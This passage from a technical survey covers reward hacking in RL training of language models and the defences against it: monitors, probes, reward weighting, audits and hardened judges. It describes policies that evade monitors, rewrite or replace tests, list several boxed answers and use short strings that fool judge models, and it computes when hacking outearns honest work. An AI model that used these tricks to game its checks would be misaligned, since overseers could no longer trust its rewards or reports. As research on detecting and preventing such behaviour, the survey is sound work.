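The comparison changes if the policy can solve some of its problems. Let $q$ be the monitor's accuracy and $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. If the monitor's errors are random, the average rewards are

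$$\text{hack}=0.5+3(1-q),\qquad \text{honest attempt}=0.5+3s-3(1-q).$$

The last term is the reward lost to false flags. Honest attempts earn more reward than hacks when $s>2(1-q)$. This requires the policy to solve more than 20% of its problems if the monitor is 90% accurate, and more than 60% if the monitor is 70% accurate.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) makes the same comparison for one case. Policies solved about 35% of problems when hacking began rising quickly, so with a 90% accurate monitor an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points and a hack 0.8. The paper's finding that easier training problems reduce hacking also fits the formula, since easier problems raise $s$.

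A larger penalty removes the dependence on $s$. With $q=0.9$, any penalty above 3.75 points makes a hack score less on average than even a failed attempt. But if the penalty is 4, a correct solution flagged by mistake scores −0.5, less than an unflagged failure.

### Ten seeds and 400 steps

Wong and colleagues tested the penalty more thoroughly, with ten seeds and 400 steps. They used two monitors: a Qwen3-235B judge, and a probe trained on related datasets without examples of this hack. They set both monitors to flag about 5% of honest responses in a validation set. They counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if the policy degenerated until it solved fewer than half as many problems as before training.

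Most runs still hacked the reward under either monitor, because the policies learned to evade it. Runs monitored by the judge ended with slightly more correct solutions than the untrained model, and runs monitored by the probe ended with slightly fewer. Both produced far fewer than runs trained without the loophole.

This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which no run hacked when the probe's flags led to a penalty. The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference, as the earlier probe had learned from examples of hacks in the same environment. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the output of three hacked runs, it too suppressed hacking, both in repeats of those runs and with seven new seeds. A team can build such a probe only after it has found the hack, so this approach is better suited to preventing a known hack than to catching an unknown one.

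The monitors' accuracy before training predicted these results poorly. Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, did at least as well as the real monitors, which had equal or higher accuracy. As with checkers, only the real monitors' errors have a pattern that the policy can learn. For the 70% monitor, matching the real ones is a low standard, because the policy hacked in most runs with real monitors, and the formula predicts that hacking would still be advantageous at a 35% success rate.

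Wong and colleagues also found that stronger and more frequent intervention suppresses hacking better but makes the policy more likely to learn to evade the monitor. A bigger penalty is therefore not always safer, even when the monitor's false flags do little damage.

### Reducing weight instead of removing responses

If a monitor is often wrong, training can use its verdicts to weight responses instead of removing them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liao and colleagues in which a tool checked responses during majority-vote training. Only 25% to 39% of the responses the tool approved were correct. Removing responses based on its verdicts hurt performance, but giving approved responses more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

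A made-up vote on the remainder problem shows how both results are possible. Three of eight responses give the correct answer, 4, two answer 16, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The tool approves one of the 4s and both 16s, so a third of its approvals are correct. If only approved responses vote, 16 wins by two votes to one. If every response votes and approved ones count as 1.5 votes, 4 wins by 3.5 to 3. With this weighting, the tool's errors can still change a close vote, but the responses it doesn't approve also count.

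Advantages can be weighted too. Gupta and Joshi report that in Wu's rebound experiment, the researchers found a direction in Phi-4-mini's activations that tracked the hack, then reduced the advantages of responses that scored high on it. The share of responses that were hacks fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction while the model wrote its responses was less effective, reducing hacking to 72.3%.

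Applying a weight after normalisation has the same drawback as zeroing, since the suspicious reward has already shifted the group's mean. The problem gets worse when rewards aren't limited to 0 and 1. If the hack in the group of eight earned a reward of 100, the correct responses would get advantages of −0.36 and the wrong ones −0.39, so training would barely distinguish them. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses how one extreme reward erases the contrast among the other responses.

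### STAR-GRPO

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, apply the weights before normalisation. Their method scores every response twice, once with the training reward and once with a second measure called the anchor. If the training reward is much higher than the anchor, the response gets a low reliability weight

$$v=e^{-\lambda\max(0,\;S-c)},$$

where $S$ is the gap between the scores after subtracting its usual value and dividing by its usual spread, $c$ is a threshold, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weight falls. In one experiment, the usual value was 0, the spread 0.1, the threshold 1.645 and $\lambda$ 2. A gap of 0.15 had no effect there, a gap of 0.2 reduced the weight to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 reduced it to 0.07.

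The method finds the group's centre using these weights and a robust fit that limits the influence of extreme rewards. It then multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on the response's reliability and the group's average reliability. Without this factor, a group of eight equally doubtful responses would get a full-strength update, because only their relative weights would count.

Tian and colleagues compare ways of applying the weights to a group with one suspicious reward. Their results below are for a group of eight responses in which only the hack is accepted and its reliability is 0.01.

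| Method | Hack | Each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Weight applied after normalisation | +0.03 | −0.38 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 in size | at most 0.0014 in size |

Weighting the mean and standard deviation is not enough, because down-weighting the hack also shrinks the standard deviation, which makes the hack's advantage larger again. STAR-GRPO avoids this by setting a minimum for the standard deviation and capping each advantage.

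The more informative of its two experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which didn't see the rubric, gave the anchor score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an outside judge.

| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Outside judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
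| Gap between them | 0.294 | 0.232 |

The outside score rose while the training reward fell slightly, as one would expect if the method had reduced hacking, but most of the gap remained. STAR-GRPO also used a second judge that ordinary GRPO didn't, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the weighting from that of the extra judge. A run that simply averaged the two judges' scores would help distinguish them.

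In the other experiment, the policy's token IDs went directly to a reward model whose vocabulary mapped them to different tokens, so strings that were meaningless as text could score highly. With ordinary GRPO, responses reached the 2,048-token length limit by step 235. STAR-GRPO avoided this, but it also switched the training reward to a score of the properly converted text. Average reliability stayed above 0.98, so the improvement probably came mostly from replacing the flawed reward.

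Neither experiment used an answer checker, but a stricter extractor that accepts only a single boxed answer could serve as the anchor for the any-box rule. The list of 21 boxes would then produce a large gap between the two scores. Tian and colleagues prove that comparing two scores can't detect a hack that raises both equally, so a wrong answer in a single box that both extractors accept would keep its full weight.

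### Penalties for suspicious formats

A reward function can also include its own rules for detecting hacks. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, do this for multiple-choice medical questions. They prompt the model to reason inside a thinking block and then answer. Some models only state the answer inside the block, and others put their reasoning before the block. In one example, the model's only reasoning about a man with itchy, watery eyes is a sentence saying that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment.

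These responses are hacks only if the task includes giving reasons in the required place. The composite reward is

$$R=w_bR_{\text{answer}}-w_aP_{\text{early}}-w_sP_{\text{misplaced}}.$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. For $P_{\text{early}}$, a sentence-embedding model compares the thinking block with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the highest similarity becomes the penalty if it exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{misplaced}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the thinking block.

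The weights determine whether the early-answer penalty deters guessing. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so if $w_a$ equals $w_b$, the penalty alone can never push the score of a correct answer with no reasoning below that of an honest wrong answer. On a problem where honest attempts usually fail, skipping the reasoning and guessing could still earn more reward on average.

Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy. They trained with REINFORCE and a learned baseline rather than GRPO, where a penalty on one response also affects the others through the group mean. A policy could still evade their rules by padding the thinking block with irrelevant medical facts to lower its similarity to the stock phrases, or by putting its reasoning after the block, where the word count doesn't apply.

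### Gating extra rewards on correctness

Adding rewards for other qualities can create a hack even when every check works as intended. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues trained models with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When the two rewards had equal weight, the models learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens, because a guess reliably earned the brevity reward, while trying to solve the problem only sometimes earned the correctness reward.

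Their defence, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. For one main reward $R_P$ and one extra reward $R_A$, both 0 or 1, it uses

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, as in the experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems that at least one of four responses solves. The last column comes from separate runs that gave the extra reward to negative answers, to imitate a flaw in a grader.

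| Reward | Pass@4, brevity | Mean tokens | Pass@4, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% extra | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Only if both are satisfied | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

Giving the extra reward a small weight was unreliable. It worked for negative answers in this model but failed in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@4 fell to 0.040. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If none of eight responses is correct and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the reward for brevity is 0.1 or 1. Gating the extra reward on correctness gives all eight a reward of 0, so the group has no effect on training.

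Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short also failed, lowering pass@4 by 5.3 points compared with training on correctness alone. A long correct solution then earns nothing, so on many problems only a lucky short guess is rewarded. Gating still gives the long solution half the reward, which probably reinforces reasoning while the policy learns to write less. Gating also worked on programming tasks, where rewarding very short running times without it taught models to write programs that exited immediately.

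The method chooses the main reward, or anchor, automatically. Before the full run, it trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measures how far each copy's output has moved from the original model's. The anchor is the reward that caused the least movement, on the theory that hacks usually look unlike the model's normal output. The method chose correctness in every setting tested. In mathematics, the Qwen copies trained on the extra reward had moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness.

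Movement is a less reliable sign if the original model already hacks. A policy that often lists several boxed answers would need little change to exploit an any-box checker, so that checker could be chosen as the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement doesn't guarantee a sound reward. The gate also can't correct a false positive in the anchor. If the correctness checker accepts the list of 21 boxes, $R_P$ is 1 and the hack earns the same reward as a correct answer, plus the brevity bonus if the list is under 200 tokens.

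## Checking a sample with a stronger check

A defence needs information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts to catch hacks that the checker accepts. A stronger check can provide it, such as a full test suite instead of a short one. If the stronger check takes little time and compute, it can replace the weaker one. Otherwise, the training program can run it on a sample of the accepted responses and change the rewards of any hacks it catches.

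In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues study which responses to audit and what reward to give a caught hack. In their experiments, audits suppressed hacking only when both choices were right.

### Which accepted responses to audit

A hack's advantage depends on how many responses in its group the checker accepts. If the checker accepts $k$ of $G$ responses and the rejected ones all have the same reward, each accepted response has the advantage

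$$A=\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(G-k)}{G\,k}}.$$

The table applies this formula to groups of 16 in which every accepted response is a hack. A label is one verdict from the stronger check.

| Accepted responses | Advantage of each hack | Total advantage of the hacks | Labels needed to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 | 12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

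(The formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 15 instead of 16, so the top value is 3.75 and not the 3.87 given earlier for a lone accepted response.)

A group with four hacks reinforces hacking as much in total as a group with twelve, but it takes a third as many labels to check. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest accepted responses first, a method they call low-pass budgeted audits. At each training step, the program leaves out groups with no accepted responses and sorts the rest from fewest to most. It then checks every accepted response in each group in turn until it has used its budget, a fixed fraction of all the accepted responses in the batch. If the next group has more accepted responses than the remaining budget covers, the program audits it with a probability that keeps the average number of checks equal to the budget.

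Suppose a batch contains three groups with 1, 4 and 12 accepted responses, all of them hacks, and the budget is five labels. The hacks' advantages total +17.2. Low-pass audits check the two smaller groups. If the penalty reverses the advantages of the caught hacks, the total falls to −3.75 and training discourages hacking. Picking groups at random, with an average of five labels, leaves an average total of +7.1, so training still reinforces hacking.

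Real groups also contain correct responses, so Li and colleagues define a measure called the hack mass. To compute it, they add up the hacks' advantages in each group, divide by the group size and sum the results over the batch. They prove that low-pass audits minimise the expected hack mass among methods that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of accepted responses, and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof requires that a label's average value doesn't rise with the number of accepted responses. This condition can fail if hacks are concentrated in groups where nearly every response is accepted.

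### The reward for a caught hack

If a caught hack gets the same reward as an ordinary failure, all responses in a group without correct responses have the same reward, and the group has no effect on training. The policy stops learning the hack from that group, but it doesn't unlearn it.

Li and colleagues use a reflected penalty instead. If an accepted response normally gets a reward of $a$ and a well-formed rejected one gets $b$, a caught hack gets $2b-a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. In the LeetCode environment, $a=3.5$ and $b=0.5$, so a caught hack gets −2.5. The table shows the penalty's effect on a group with four hacks and twelve failures.

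| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (ordinary failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The penalty exactly reverses every advantage in the group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any reward below 0.5 would have almost the same effect here. A much milder penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking in a single run. Without this division, only $2b-a$ reverses the advantages exactly.

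As a side effect, honest failures gain probability in a fully audited group whenever the hacks outnumber the correct responses. This is less harmful than reinforcing hacks, but it doesn't teach the policy to solve the problem.

### Results in two coding environments

Li and colleagues tested the method in the two environments described earlier, LeetCode with a replaceable test function and Countdown-Code with an editable test file. The main runs started from checkpoints where about a quarter of responses were hacks and continued for 40 steps. The stronger check ran the problem's real tests in LeetCode, and in Countdown-Code it compared the expression with the original numbers and target.

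The table gives the LeetCode results. The late hack rate is the share of responses in the last ten training steps that are hacks. Ranges and the last row cover three random seeds, and the other late hack rates come from one seed.

| Responses audited | Reward for a caught hack | Late hack rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| Fewest accepted first, a third of the total | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
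| Groups in random order, a third of the total | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Single responses at random, a third of the total | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Eight groups with the fewest accepted | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups with the fewest accepted | −2.5 | 0.0% | 1,779 |
| All accepted responses | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | all |
| All accepted responses | −2.5 | 0.0% | all |

Low-pass audits removed hacking within about ten steps. Both low-pass and random-order audits had a budget of a third of the accepted responses, but low-pass audits used only 53% as many labels because fewer responses passed once hacking had stopped. Their labels were also more likely to identify a hack, with 55% to 63% doing so in the first five steps, compared with 44% to 46% for random-order audits.

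Without the penalty, caught hacks got the same reward as ordinary failures, and auditing the eight groups with the fewest accepted responses did no better than auditing eight random groups.

Even auditing everything didn't reliably remove hacking with the milder reward. In the earlier penalty experiments, resetting every hack to the same 0.5 points kept hacking at about 0%, but those runs started from a model that almost never hacked. Preventing a hack from spreading is probably easier than reversing one that the policy already uses often.

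The low-pass runs also nearly eliminated responses that replaced the test function but still solved the problem. Such responses had sustained the behaviour in the earlier screening experiments. In the last ten steps, at most 0.4% of responses in the low-pass runs replaced the function at all, compared with 84% to 95% under random order.

On new LeetCode problems, low-pass audits left hacks in at most 0.3% of responses, while random audits left them in 49% to 62%. There was no detectable difference in accuracy. The policy trained with random audits replaced the test function almost everywhere, including on problems it could solve, but it still solved as many problems. The low-pass audits therefore replaced hacks with failed attempts that contained no hack, and did not improve the policy's programming ability.

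In Countdown-Code, the penalty was −0.8 and the audit budget was 28% of accepted responses. In a single seed, late hacking was 0.08% with low-pass audits and 50.1% with random-order audits. Here the honest policy also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems. A Countdown-Code hack changes the target instead of solving the original problem, so it replaces correct work more directly than an extra function does in LeetCode.

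Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a similar result from majority-vote training. In one study, supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method targeted particular problems, but not when it chose them at random.

### Predicting the outcome from one checkpoint

The hack mass can be calculated before training. Li and colleagues used a run's starting checkpoint to sample responses to about 1,000 prompts, then calculated the hack mass that each audit method would produce. A negative value predicted that hacking would end below 2%, and a positive value predicted that it would end at 10% or more.

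The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had recorded it in advance for 16 of the 39 runs, and it held in 13 of those. The other three ended between the two thresholds. This is a useful test of the theory, but the runs came from two environments and used related methods, and the researchers did not compare the rule with a simpler predictor.

The prediction that too small a budget would fail was correct. In LeetCode, auditing 10% of accepted responses left hacking late in training at 40% and 45% in two seeds, while auditing 20% brought it to 0.3% or less. With 10% auditing, a much heavier penalty of −11.5 reduced hacking only briefly. The rate fell to about 2%, rose to 10% by the end of the 40 steps, and reached 45% within ten more steps when the researchers continued the run.

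The sign of the hack mass is more informative than its size. One method that audited only parts of groups produced a more negative hack mass than low-pass audits but ended with more hacking, at 48% against 31%. The hack mass treats all hacks alike, but the change in the policy also depends on how changing one response's probability affects the others through shared weights.

### The cost of noisy corrections

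Random audits can also work if the correction is larger. With inverse-probability weighting, a program that audits each accepted response with probability $p$ multiplies the correction for a caught hack by $1/p$. A caught hack's reward is then

$$a+\frac{(2b-a)-a}{p},$$

so that, on average, hacks get the same reward as under a full audit. In Countdown-Code, with $p=0.28$, a caught hack gets −5.94.

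Dividing by the group's standard deviation weakens this method. If a group of eight contains four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack, that hack's reward of −5.94 lowers the mean so much that the three uncaught hacks each get an advantage of +0.59. The caught hack gets only −2.42, because an advantage in a group of eight can't fall below −2.47, however large the penalty. Averaged over the possible numbers of hacks caught, this group's hack mass is slightly positive. In Li and colleagues' runs with this method, late hacking was 19% with the division and 0.8% without it.

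Even without the division, the noise appears to reduce accuracy. In three Countdown-Code seeds, accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points higher with low-pass audits than with inverse-probability weighting, although both suppressed hacking. It was also 8.0 to 11.5 points higher than with a method that randomly audits whole groups and enlarges the resulting change in their advantages.

A full audit came within about two points of low-pass audits in either direction. On a given batch, the full audit has the same average update as the group method, so the average update can't explain the group method's loss. That leaves the randomness of the audits as the remaining explanation. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers made groups with fewer accepted responses more likely to be audited, though they tried this with only one seed.

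Low-pass audits matched a full audit with 28% of its labels. Even fewer labels could be enough, because a selection rule that used advance knowledge of which responses were hacks performed as well with less than half as many labels as the low-pass audits.

### Limits of the audit experiments

The runs last only 40 steps, so they don't show whether hacking would return later. Audits also seem less effective when they start late. With a 20% budget, low-pass audits that began at step 80 of the unaudited LeetCode run removed hacking, but those that began at step 120 left it at 31%.

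The first table suggests why. When every response in a group is a hack, auditing them all and applying the same penalty gives each one zero advantage. As hacking spreads, more groups become all hacks, and more of the remaining hacks are in groups with many accepted responses, which low-pass audits check last. In the runs with the milder reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 accepted responses rose from about half to over 80%.

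Li and colleagues also assume that the stronger check is reliable. If it wrongly rejects a correct solution, the reflected penalty makes that solution less likely. The damage would be greatest on hard problems. If the only accepted response in a group of 16 is correct, a mistaken audit changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, and low-pass audits check such groups first.

Such mistakes are realistic when checking code. Zhang examined the extra MBPP tests and found that only about half of the rewarded programs they rejected were actually wrong. Auditing with those tests and a reflected penalty could therefore punish many correct programs. A hack that passes both checks is also a problem, because it keeps its full reward and the policy can learn to favour it.

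### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of the update without changing the rewards. Let $p = p_G + p_H$ again be the probability that a response is accepted, where $p_G$ is the probability of an accepted correct response and $p_H$ is the probability of a hack. Ordinary training moves the weights along $\nabla p$, which may raise both $p_G$ and $p_H$. The audits provide an estimate of $\nabla p_H$, the direction in which $p_H$ grows fastest. Moving the weights in the opposite direction reduces hacks, but may also reduce correct responses because both depend on the same weights.

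Projected audit correction removes the part of $\nabla p_H$ that points along $\nabla p$ and moves the weights against what is left. The correction is

$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla p_H-\frac{\nabla p\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}\,\nabla p\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This movement doesn't change acceptance to first order. Any probability that hacks lose through the correction must therefore go to correct responses, provided the checker never rejects a correct response.

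A simple example is a model with two weights, where $\nabla p=(1,0)$ and $\nabla p_H=(0.5,0.4)$. The table shows the rates of change that each correction causes when $\lambda=1$.

| Correction | Hacks | Correct responses | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move against all of $\nabla p_H$ | −0.41 | −0.09 | −0.50 |
| Move against the projected part | −0.16 | +0.16 | 0 |

Ordinary training increases hacks at a rate of 0.5, so the projected correction reduces hacks overall only if $\lambda$ is above about 3.1. Moya and colleagues prove the general form of this condition, and also prove that correct responses increase whenever the correction is strong enough to make hacks decrease.

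The theorem also limits the hacked share $h$ over time:

$$h(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,h(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right).$$

Here $D$ is an upper bound on the pressure from ordinary training towards hacks, and $\kappa$ measures how effectively the correction acts on them. The starting share fades, but continued pressure can sustain some hacking. Doubling $\lambda$ halves that remainder. The result assumes exact gradients, correct audit labels and audits that cover every hack the policy produces. Partial audits can also work if the hacks they catch point in a similar direction to the rest.

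Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which the checker compares only the last two digits. The figures are averages over five seeds after 20 rounds.

| Training | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
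| Unprojected correction, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for a full audit. The projection made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. Under full audits, correctness reached 85% by round 5 with the projection and 66% without it.

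The task favours the method because the starting model already solved nearly a third of the problems, so audits only had to make those solutions more common. Moya and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When Li and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, the original method made the policy collapse in a single step. They then tried an adapted version in Countdown-Code, where late hacking was 65% with the projection and 15% without it. This comparison used a modified method and only one seed, so it doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the good result may not carry over to other training settings.

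### Checks that close one loophole

Some hacks have a clear enough pattern that a better check can run on every response. For example, Helff and colleagues' stricter checker for the train puzzles renames the trains and cars before testing a rule, so a list of names gets no reward.

The check takes little extra computation, because the program only has to apply the rule to a renamed puzzle. But it depends on the structure of the task, and someone has to know about the shortcut first. It would also accept a response that still listed the trains but replaced each name with a detailed description of the train's cars.

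Repairing weak tests can also be inexpensive. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated repair process that fixed 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. In Zhang's MBPP tasks, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the reward going to false positives on those suites. These repairs fix only the gaps that an audit has found.

Other second checks cover rejected responses, because rule checkers often reject correct answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks rejected responses. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The survey notes that nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate.

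Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker works the same way. It produced a 2.3-point gain but increased training time by 25.7%, probably in part because their model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

A second opinion on rejected responses cannot remove a hack that the rule checker has already accepted. If the rule accepts a share $\text{FPR}_1$ of wrong responses and the model accepts a share $\text{FPR}_2$ of the remaining ones, the combined false-positive rate is

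$$\text{FPR}_1+(1-\text{FPR}_1)\,\text{FPR}_2.$$

The combined false-positive rate is never lower than the rule's own rate. The added errors can also be easy to exploit. For example, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker accepted lone brackets. TinyV and hybrid checkers therefore address false negatives, but they need separate protection against hacks of the model that rechecks rejected answers.

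A process reward model, a third kind of second check, helps when the answer checker rejects every response in a group, which is common on hard problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got no reward on 45.6% of prompts from the MATH dataset. A process reward model can still distinguish between such responses by scoring their individual steps, but a policy trained directly on those scores may learn to write steps that score well but lead to wrong answers.

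*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits this risk by using step scores only when every response in the group has a reward of 0. If the answer checker accepts some responses and rejects others, training uses ordinary GRPO. If it rejects them all, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The method then subtracts the group's mean from each sum and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that step.

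| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Step scores combined into one reward, used everywhere | 10.0% |
| VeriGate without the restriction to unrewarded groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves on ordinary GRPO by about 20%, which is the average of the relative gains on each benchmark. The average gain is 3.0 percentage points, and about two thirds of it comes from one benchmark, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain is 1.6 points. VeriGate also needs a second model, with 7 billion parameters in the main runs, to score the steps in unrewarded groups.

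The restriction reduced hacking of the step scorer. On a set of hard prompts, a policy trained on combined step scores got 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from another scorer. VeriGate's policy got 0.20 from the training scorer and 0.14 from the other. However, both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the closer agreement between scorers is only weak evidence of better reasoning.

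Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy can't gain by raising or rescaling all the step sums for a prompt in the same way. The proof doesn't cover changes that affect some responses more than others. For example, if every step scores 0.5, the first step of a six-step solution has a sum of 3, while the first step of a three-step solution has a sum of 1.5. A policy might therefore benefit from splitting its work into more steps.

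VeriGate does not protect against hacks of the answer checker. Once the checker accepts one list of 21 boxes in a group of eight responses, the group has a reward, so the method returns to ordinary GRPO. If the other seven responses fail, the list gets the usual advantage of a lone accepted response.

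## Whether defences last under longer training

Most trials of defences last a few hundred training steps, and the audit experiments lasted only 40. With longer training, hacking could return if the policy finds a new exploit or a form of the old one that the defence misses. The best evidence comes from trials that continued well past the point where hacking normally starts, and from researchers who repaired a checker and then attacked it again.

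### Alternating with a trusted check

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of an exact checker could rescue training in their arithmetic environment. They used it at every tenth or every second step of a run, and a flawed checker at the other steps.

For flaws that would otherwise have stalled training, a trusted check on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep the policy improving, though it learned more slowly than with the exact checker. With the "python" trigger, checking one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it took a trusted check on every second step.

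In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The exact checker does not penalise the trigger, because a correct response earns a reward of 1 with or without it. Once every response contains the trigger, the flawed checker's steps no longer change the policy. Only the trusted steps can, and a 500-step run with one trusted step in ten has only 50 of them, which explains the delay.

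A similar calculation suggests why sparse checks fail against "python". Without a defence, Qwen's accuracy fell to 0.6%. At that accuracy, a group of four responses has a 2.4% chance of containing a correct one, so a trusted step would provide a learning signal in only one or two of its 64 groups. More frequent checks probably work because they act before correct answers become this rare.

Alternation therefore limits the damage from a hack but doesn't remove the hack. If an engineer stopped the trusted steps after a successful run, the flawed checker would accept every response from the resulting policy, right or wrong, so it couldn't correct any new mistakes.

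Without a defence, accuracy can also plateau and then fall. When Egashira and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO and a loose tolerance, accuracy levelled off and then began to fall slightly after about step 200, so a 200-step run would not have shown the decline.

### Attacking a hardened judge again

The audits included a search for short strings that make a model judge accept wrong responses. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) developed this search in *AdvJudge-Zero* and used its results to repair the judge. The search builds strings of up to seven tokens by repeatedly adding tokens to which the judge assigns high probability, and keeps the strings that change the judge's verdict from no to yes. The strings are fairly natural text, so a policy might plausibly write them during training.

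Li and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on 10,000 examples to make it harder to exploit. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and the other half included the discovered strings and realistic wrong answers. For Qwen3-30B, this cut the false-positive rate on the discovered strings from 99.4% to 3.7%.

Gupta and Joshi then trained policies with GRPO, using ten random seeds for each combination of judge and dataset. With the original judge, five runs collapsed on MATH and three on GSM8K. With the hardened judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. They report that the collapsed MATH runs mostly settled on empty outputs, within about 170 steps. Hardening reduced the mean number of false positives over ten seeds from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The median better reflects an ordinary run, because a few collapsed runs can dominate the mean.

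Twenty runs without a collapse are strong evidence of an improvement, but they don't rule out occasional failures. If the true collapse rate is the same on both datasets, a rate of 14% would still produce no collapses in 20 runs about one time in twenty.

Gupta and Joshi report that a fresh search found new strings with false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31% against the hardened judges. Even these lower rates could make hacking worthwhile on hard problems. The policy's true accuracy was 19.0% with the hardened judge (15.4% with the original), so always writing a string that was accepted on 31% of problems would earn more reward than trying to solve them. As in the audits, though, the search may find strings that the policy never would.

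Blocking known strings would be simpler than retraining the judge, but it works only for some judges. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained special symbols, role markers, answer labels or words that state a verdict. This cut the false-positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge based on Llama. For Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it. If these strings were blocked during training, a policy would still have many others to find.

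The variety of training examples also affects how well a hardened judge resists new strings. When Li and colleagues sampled Omni-Judge's training strings without regard to type, it still accepted 32.3% of wrong responses on strings from other model families. Sampling evenly from nine types of exploit reduced this to 10.0%. The two sampling methods worked equally well for Qwen3-30B, the judge used in the GRPO runs, so those runs don't show whether variety helps during training.

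### Hacking that retreats and returns

A falling hack rate can also be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) saw Phi-4-mini's hacking rebound when they trained it and Llama-3.2-3B for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 256 responses per step. The models could rewrite the function that tested their code, though the prompt didn't suggest it.

| Steps | Behaviour |
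|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Many responses rewrite the tests, but their own solutions fail the new tests |
| About 10 to 25 | The policy mostly tries to solve the problems and rarely succeeds |
| From about 25 | The policy replaces the tests with print statements, which always pass |

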